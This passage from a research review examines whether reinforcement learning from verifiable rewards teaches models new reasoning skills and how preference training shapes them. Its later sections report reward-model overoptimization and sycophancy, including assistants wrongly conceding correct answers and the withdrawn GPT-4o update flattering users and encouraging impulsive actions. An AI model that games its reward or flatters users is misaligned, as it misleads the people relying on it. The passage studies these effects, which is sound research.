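One experiment used 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. Suppose f removes vowels and g removes any letter that repeats the one before it. Then f turns "banana" into "bnn", and g turns "bnn" into "bn", so g(f("banana")) is "bn". In the other order, g leaves "banana" unchanged and f turns it into "bnn", so f(g("banana")) is "bnn". To solve such a problem, the model has to know both functions and apply them in the right order.

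In the first stage, the researchers taught Llama the separate functions. They gave it each definition, had it work out examples, and then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, they applied RLVR to problems that gave only the function names. They trained Llama on combinations of one group of functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

RLVR on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. RLVR on pairs, by contrast, raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from about 1% to 15%, although the model had not trained on anything longer than a pair.

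The researchers also trained a model on the same pairs using rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct attempts.

| Training on pairs | Pairs of new functions | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RLVR | 64% | 27% |

Both models started from the same parameters and were trained on the same problems, so the difference came from how training used their attempts. This is unusually direct evidence that the objective matters as well as the data.

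With more attempts per problem, the gap between the RLVR model and the model it was trained from shrank on single functions and pairs, but on chains of five it grew from 4 percentage points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1024. Before RLVR on pairs, the model ignored some functions or misread how they fitted together in most of its answers to chains of three. Afterwards, it no longer ignored functions, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

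The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18, the solver can reach 99 by calculating 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. RLVR on combined string functions raised this to 35%, while RLVR on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely, even after the same training on combined string functions.

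### Is it enough to practise the separate steps?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that practising individual steps can be enough to let a model solve combinations of them it hasn't seen. Suppose a problem needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises accuracy on each step to 70%, it will succeed in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of attempts. Making each step about 2.3 times as reliable therefore makes full solutions about 70 times as common.

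To test this, they trained models with RLVR on single operations in four made-up systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. In one system, each item is a set of three letters that stand for numbers from 0 to 25. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B, because the numbers in each position are added and the count returns to 0 after 25. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so their pretraining was again unknown.

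Before RLVR, a model failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 22.6% of these problems in at least one attempt in eight, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of the accuracies on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

This result differs from that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model barely improved on combinations after practising single functions, probably because the models in the two experiments were limited by different weaknesses. At 90% accuracy per function, a model that combined functions properly would get about 81% of pairs and 73% of chains of three right. The string model did far worse because it didn't combine the functions properly. Wang and colleagues' chains repeat one operation, as in a long sum, and their models had probably seen many such calculations.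 Practising the steps helps if a model is limited by errors in the steps, but not if it can't join them together.

Most related studies suggest that models need separate practice at combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but almost always failed problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on tasks that combined them, although training on the combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

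*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an exception. After training on six separate skills for writing programs that simulate moving objects, a model could write programs that combined them, but it still scored near zero when the motion required a new kind of solution. The paper attributes the success at combining skills to the fact that a model can join working parts of a program without inventing a new line of reasoning.

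Even practising combinations may not help a model whose earlier training included none. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned small algebra problems separately and then received reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. It improved only if its earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that Llama 3.1's training data already included ordinary program code in which functions are applied to the results of other functions.

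A model might also solve longer problems because it has become better at producing long answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested this explanation by examining the structure of Countdown solutions. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used new arrangements of operations. They learned balanced arrangements, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, such as a − (b × (c + d)), and some nested forms remained unreliable. Some arrangements were harder than others at the same depth, so the models were learning more than how to produce longer answers.

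### New shortcuts from known rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested combination in a model whose pretraining they controlled. They invented a language with 20 symbols and rules for replacing each symbol with a longer string, or a string with its symbol. They pretrained a small model on long chains of single replacements. During RLVR, the model then had to reduce a long string to one target symbol. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, but not on whether each replacement followed the rules.

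An answer could contain at most 256 tokens, which is too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. The model needed shortcuts, but its pretraining data contained none. For example, if the rules allow it to replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", it can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a", or learn to go from "bae" to "a" in one step. Another kind of shortcut makes two separate replacements at once.

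The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, the model could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts. It first became better at single replacements. Later, it began to use shortcuts that merged several replacements, and these eventually became more common than single replacements. The model also reused the shortcuts it had found rather than relying on a new lucky guess each time.

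Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stalled. The model it trained learned many invalid shortcuts, which sometimes appear in answers that happen to end with the right symbol. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the successes, including the 2 that contain the shortcut. GRPO also uses the failures, and because the shortcut is more common in them, it makes the shortcut rarer. This may also help explain the large gap that Yuan and colleagues found between the two methods.

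Models still developed shortcuts only if their pretraining text contained runs of consecutive reductions. The order of the reductions mattered as well as their number. Of two models trained on about the same number of reductions, the one with fewer of them in a row developed far fewer shortcuts.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger, which had to simplify logic circuits within a token limit. There were four groups of 40 circuits, in increasing order of difficulty. After RLVR, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the respective groups, with 16 attempts at each circuit. Before RLVR, it had rarely solved any of these even with 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it also correctly used a shortcut on 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied, although neither the examples nor the training problems had required it.

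The token limit narrows what this result shows. RLVR clearly taught a shorter procedure, but a base model might solve some of the hard problems one step at a time if it had more tokens. The result therefore doesn't establish that RLVR made these problems solvable for the first time.

### What counts as a new skill?

These studies use different tests, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

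| Study | What counts as new | Comparison with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Solving longer problems with every step correct | Higher pass@128 |
| Yuan and colleagues | A strategy that combines known skills to solve previously unsolvable problems | A gap that widens up to about 1,000 attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | Success in at least 12.5% of attempts | No success in 128 attempts |
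| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Valid shortcuts that were absent from pretraining | Problems rarely or never solved in 1,024 attempts |

Whether an improvement counts as a new skill or as amplification can depend on the number of attempts in the test. In the five-step example, the model starts with a success rate of 0.24%, which gives it about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 independent attempts and about a 92% chance in 1,024. The same improvement could therefore count as a new skill with 128 attempts and as amplification with 1,024.

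Inspecting the solutions avoids some of this difficulty. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check that a shortcut was valid and missing from the pretraining data. By that standard, RLVR produced something new. However, the shortcut used only known rules, so it would not count as new under a definition that excludes skills with any familiar parts. Zhao and colleagues tracked the formats of answers, so their results mainly show which existing behaviours became more common.

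The studies use different terms, but their findings agree on much. RLVR made models more reliable on familiar problems, and could take them beyond those problems when they had the necessary parts of a solution and sometimes succeeded at the training tasks. None of the studies showed a model learning those parts from right-or-wrong rewards alone, though Yuan and colleagues leave open whether it could with enough training. *Primitives and Paths* similarly notes that a model that never produces a complete solution may still have the parts of one.

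### What may not carry over to large models

The strongest reason for caution in applying these results to larger models comes from the experiments themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that a 150-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model moved to different formats after the same pretraining and reward training. Results may change again in models hundreds of times larger.

Large models are also trained on far more varied text. The 100-million-parameter models were trained only on generated arithmetic problems, so the researchers could leave out a setting or a level of difficulty entirely. A commercial model's training data probably includes something related to almost any ordinary task. The model may therefore have more parts to combine, but it is harder to tell which tasks are beyond its pretraining.

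Real tasks are also harder to break into known steps. A program can list and check each step of an arithmetic problem, but a mathematician may not know in advance which parts a proof needs. Yuan and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work.

There is some evidence that training on combinations helps larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of checkable problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, and tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 40.3% after RLVR on single problems and 69.4% after training on pairs. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58.5% and 78.4%. But both models already solved many of the chains without training on pairs, so the gains could come from greater reliability. Researchers still dispute how often RLVR takes large models beyond what their base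 models can do.

The range of problems a model can solve also changes during training. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations made some problems with 15 to 20 operations solvable, and those could become the next training set. Zhang and colleagues suggest selecting new problems in this way as the model improves. Repeating this might take a model well past the problems its base model could solve in 128 attempts, even if each round used only problems that the current model sometimes solved.

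## Comparing real models before and after reinforcement learning

Some developers release both a base model and the version they trained from it with reinforcement learning. Researchers can give both models the same problems and compare the results. Unlike in the experiments with generated problems, they can't inspect all of the pretraining text, but the models are much larger and many of the problems come from real competitions. RLVR usually makes these models far more accurate on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also enables them to solve problems that the base models couldn't solve at all.

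### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The company skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model tried.

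The model was prompted to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

During reinforcement learning, the model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. One intermediate version interrupted an algebra solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. Around that time, the word "wait" suddenly became much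 more common in its answers.

DeepSeek presented these habits as ones the model had developed by itself. In an appendix to the same paper, DeepSeek adds that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

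The AIME scores fit that account. If the base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, it would solve 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but pass@1 can rise a lot without the model becoming able to solve any new problems.

### Do base models catch up with more attempts?

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, on six tests ranging from school word problems to the AIME. They also tested models on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures.

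The RLVR models did better when each model had one or a few attempts. The base models overtook them with more attempts, usually after tens or hundreds and sometimes after only about four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on:

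| GRPO steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even on the problems used in training, the model became more reliable but could solve slightly fewer of them. This can happen when, for example, training lowers the success rate on a problem from 2% to zero. Pass@1 barely changes, but pass@256 falls because the problem previously had a 99% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts.

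On the 2024 AIME, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. The small model could therefore learn to solve more problems, but it had not done so through RLVR on its own attempts.

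Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve, and that all the reasoning in the RLVR models already exists in their base models. Their evidence does not fully support the second claim. They based it partly on the base model giving high probability to the RLVR model's answers, which they checked on only two problems.

### Lucky guesses

A base model might also catch up by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another language model judged each attempt's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by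 hand.

Researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On the 2024 and 2025 AIME math contests, the base model caught up given enough attempts when only the final answer had to be right. When the reasoning also had to be right, the RLVR model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

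The result did not hold on every test. On easier mathematics problems, the base model reached correct solutions within a few attempts, so RLVR could improve little. RLVR did not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because the model had been trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.41. Under GRPO, sound attempts get an average advantage of about +1.00 and flawed ones about −0.43, so sound reasoning becomes more common even though the program checks only the answer.

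The effect holds only on average, though. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model soon answered nearly all the easier practice questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

Guessing probably explains some of the base models' success on the AIME, but it can't explain all of the results. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that were easiest to guess, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model reasoned soundly at least once on five of the six problems they could judge, and the RLVR model did so on four of six. The base models also caught up in programming, where code must pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works.

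### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that the RLVR runs were too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reports that prolonged training can extend what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. *ProRL* attributes the earlier results to training on a single subject and stopping before the models began to explore. In the table above, pass@256 falls as training continues, but that run covered one subject and lasted 450 steps.

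*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. It examined 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so for these problems RLVR had only raised the success rate. In another experiment, accuracy seemed to have stopped improving, but 2,000 more training steps raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%. That rise alone can't show whether the base model could already solve the additional problems with enough attempts.

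Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend the range directly. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, so they gave the model some help with such problems. They repeated three steps three times:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs.
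2. Choose 20 problems near the limit of what it can solve, and train it on solutions from a teacher model.
3. Apply RLVR to a range of problems that suits the model's current level.

Across five models, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. There were 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

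This shows that the limit can move, but not that rewards alone can move it, because the teacher's solutions brought in reasoning from outside. The main comparison also lacks a model trained only on those solutions, so it can't show how much RLVR added.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B scored 0% on a single attempt at both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20% on both contests for the base version of that model. If the test settings lowered the starting scores, part of the improvement may have come from the models learning to cope with those settings.

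### Which changes produce the gain?

Zhang and colleagues changed how a base model writes its answers and measured how much of RLVR's improvement each change reproduced, rather than counting solved problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The RLVR model also consistently began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model opened in many ways. The RLVR model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its answers were twice as long.

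If RLVR only makes the base model's most likely answers more frequent, sampling those answers more often should give the same gain without training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales the results. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, far short of the RLVR model's 84.4%. On the AIME, it brought no consistent gain.

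Power sampling favours answers that are already likely, whether or not they are right, so it can't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. A reward favours correct answers even when they start out rare. RLVR may therefore do more than make likely answers likelier, even if it draws on solutions the base model could already produce. One limitation of the test is that answers had to fit within 8,192 tokens. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%.

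The next test combined the two models. At every token, the program compared the models' most likely choices. It used the RLVR model's token when they differed and otherwise sampled one from the base model. The RLVR model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from RLVR.

Because every one of these answers began with "Alright", Zhang and colleagues also tested that word by itself.

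| How the answer is written | pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| RLVR model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RLVR model | 19.3% | 100% |

One opening word recovered about a third of the improvement, so the base model could already do better than it normally did. The estimate is rough because the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. After the same opening, the RLVR model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points.

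Those later choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" where a check seemed likely cut its score to 4.5%, and forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening cut it to 0.3%. In a sample of successful combined answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only about 2%. The RLVR model seems to have learned when a check or a change of direction would help, and inserting the words by rule mostly disrupted the reasoning.

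Replacing 4% of the tokens is a bigger change than it sounds. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each had roughly 250 replacements, and each replacement affected everything the base model wrote next. The RLVR model also had to run at every step to find where the two models differed.

With 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the RLVR model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the RLVR model probably isn't. So although RLVR usually narrows the range of problems a model can solve, the choices it teaches can help on more problems when the base model supplies the rest of the answer and keeps more of its variety.

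### Why the same reward helps some models more

The same training can help one base model much more than another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B identical reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

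The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. As Qwen improved, it checked its results and changed its approach more often, while Llama rarely did either.

To find out whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Training on solutions with the habits but wrong answers worked equally well. Training on solutions filled with placeholder tokens did not help, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

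They then changed the pretraining data. They used a larger Qwen model to rewrite mathematical web pages as questions, reasoning and answers, and made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. One set came from pages that showed the four habits, and the control set came from pages that mostly lacked them. They trained Llama further on one set or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen after training on the first set, but improved little after training on the control set.

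This is good evidence that earlier training data can determine how much a model gains from the same reward. It also weakens the idea that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's self-checking came from the reward alone, since a base model can have such habits before any reward training. But the experiment covers only one puzzle, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

### Random and wrong rewards

If a base model already has useful habits, even a meaningless reward might bring them out. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when the reward depended only on the answer's format or favoured wrong answers. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or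 got worse with these rewards, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

A random reward gives right and wrong answers the same average advantage, so the improvement must come from something else, possibly the clipping in GRPO. If clipping limits each increase to 20% of the old probability, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. This could strengthen what the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of program code, which may improve its answers. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and they report that random rewards also improve some models outside the Qwen family.

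Memorization may also explain why meaningless rewards can improve a model's scores. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards push the model towards retrieving stored answers instead of working them out.

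The prompt may also affect the comparison. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to how a question is formatted, and that leaving out their usual instruction can make the starting score too low. Training could then produce a large apparent gain just by restoring the expected format.

The result also depends on how much training a model has already had. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random and correct rewards to the same model at different points in its earlier training. At early points, neither helped much. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still helped little. During mid-training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

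These results complicate the dispute about pass@k, because most of the evidence comes from Qwen models. If a base model remembers part of a test, it may eventually produce the right answers without being able to solve similar new problems. Its pass@256 would then exaggerate its ability, and RLVR would seem to add less than it did. An improvement in pass@1 could also mislead, if the reward mostly helped the model recall answers. Results on new problems are therefore much better evidence than results on MATH-500.

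### What small models can show about frontier systems

The models in these experiments mostly have between 1 and 32 billion parameters and received little reinforcement learning by commercial standards. Yue and colleagues' own 450-step run used about 460,000 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is nearly a hundred times larger and was trained on more than ten times as many attempts.

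In a later talk, Yue and colleagues reported a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral that was close to the frontier in mid-2025. Its base model caught up with it in the same way. They still limited their conclusion to the training methods open-source developers were using at the time, and suggested that larger models, more varied tasks, feedback on intermediate steps and practice with tools might change the result.

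The length of the task could matter even more, because gains on single steps multiply, as in the earlier five-step example. If a proof depends on 100 decisions, raising the success rate on each from 80% to 99% increases the chance of a complete proof from about one in five billion to 37 in 100. RLVR would only have amplified steps the base model could already take, but in practice the base model would never produce the finished proof.

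Comparisons at 256 or 1,024 attempts are most informative about problems with fairly short solutions. They can't rule out that the same kind of training gives frontier systems abilities on long tasks that their base models effectively lack. Gains on contest problems don't guarantee gains on long tasks either, because longer tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes that better word choices at 4% of positions might not fix.

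The finding that preparation matters is more likely to carry over to other models, because several kinds of experiment support it. Gandhi and colleagues changed how a model responded to reinforcement learning by changing its earlier training data, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue found the same effect in arithmetic experiments on models trained from scratch. Commercial developers can prepare their models in the same way during mid-training, so a model may already have much of the reasoning ability that an outsider would credit to RLVR. Outsiders can't measure the model's score just before RLVR if the developer keeps earlier versions private.

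## Experiments on training with human preferences

No program can reliably grade a story, a summary or a reply to a vague request, so developers can't use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for these tasks. Instead, they train models on people's judgments. Training on these judgments made language models much easier to use. Experiments also link it to flattery, less varied answers and overconfidence, though it is not the only cause of any of them.

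### What InstructGPT gained and lost

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of web pages, which is different from following a user's instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned it into InstructGPT through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors wrote good answers for the fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts.

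The contractors then compared answers from different models, and preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are score gaps of 1.73 and 0.90, so the prompt alone roughly halved the gap.

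InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at keeping to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. On tasks like summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, it made things up in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It could also answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its training data contained very few such requests. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting. Much of the improvement therefore came from amplifying abilities GPT-3 already had, so that a plain request was enough to use them.

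InstructGPT's first version did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and French-to-English translation. Preference training gave no credit for these skills, but next-token prediction on the original pretraining text did. When Ouyang and colleagues added it to the reinforcement learning objective, the model recovered most of the loss, and raters liked its answers about as much as before.

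The experiment also shows that training data matters even when the objective stays the same. The researchers trained GPT-3 by imitation on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks. On customers' prompts, this model did slightly worse than the one trained only to imitate the contractors' answers, which had seen far fewer examples. The public collections consisted largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

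### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only predicts what raters will choose, and its mistakes matter more as a language model is optimised more strongly for a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

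The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

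| Responses to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The response with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 is worse, on average, than the one with the highest proxy score out of 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

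Answer length is a simple example of how this happens. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model will probably keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length is no longer useful. Optimisation then produces those overlong answers. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

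Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on the recorded choices. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

More comparison data increases the achievable gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. A developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. By this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data-imposed limit on the gain by only about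 11%.

### Sycophancy in the preference data

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was common in commercial assistants in 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five of them in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), partly by replying to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

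The researchers tested whether raters had rewarded this by analysing 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published preference dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose a response. No single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

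The effect is small, but optimisation can enlarge small preferences, as the penalised optimum shows. In practice, some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two forms decreased when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

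### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this behaviour to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the model's memory of past conversations could make the problem worse in some cases.

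A modest change in the weights given to different reward signals can reverse what training rewards. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.5. The answer loses 0.06 points overall if user ratings have 20% of the weight, but gains 0.08 if they have 40%.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly used the same kind of evidence. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The account is the developer's early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

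### Which stage makes models sycophantic?

Two studies from late 2026 measured sycophancy in open models at each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model drops a correct answer under pressure, whether it agrees with a user's stated opinion, and whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice. Higher scores on each test mean more sycophancy.

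| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
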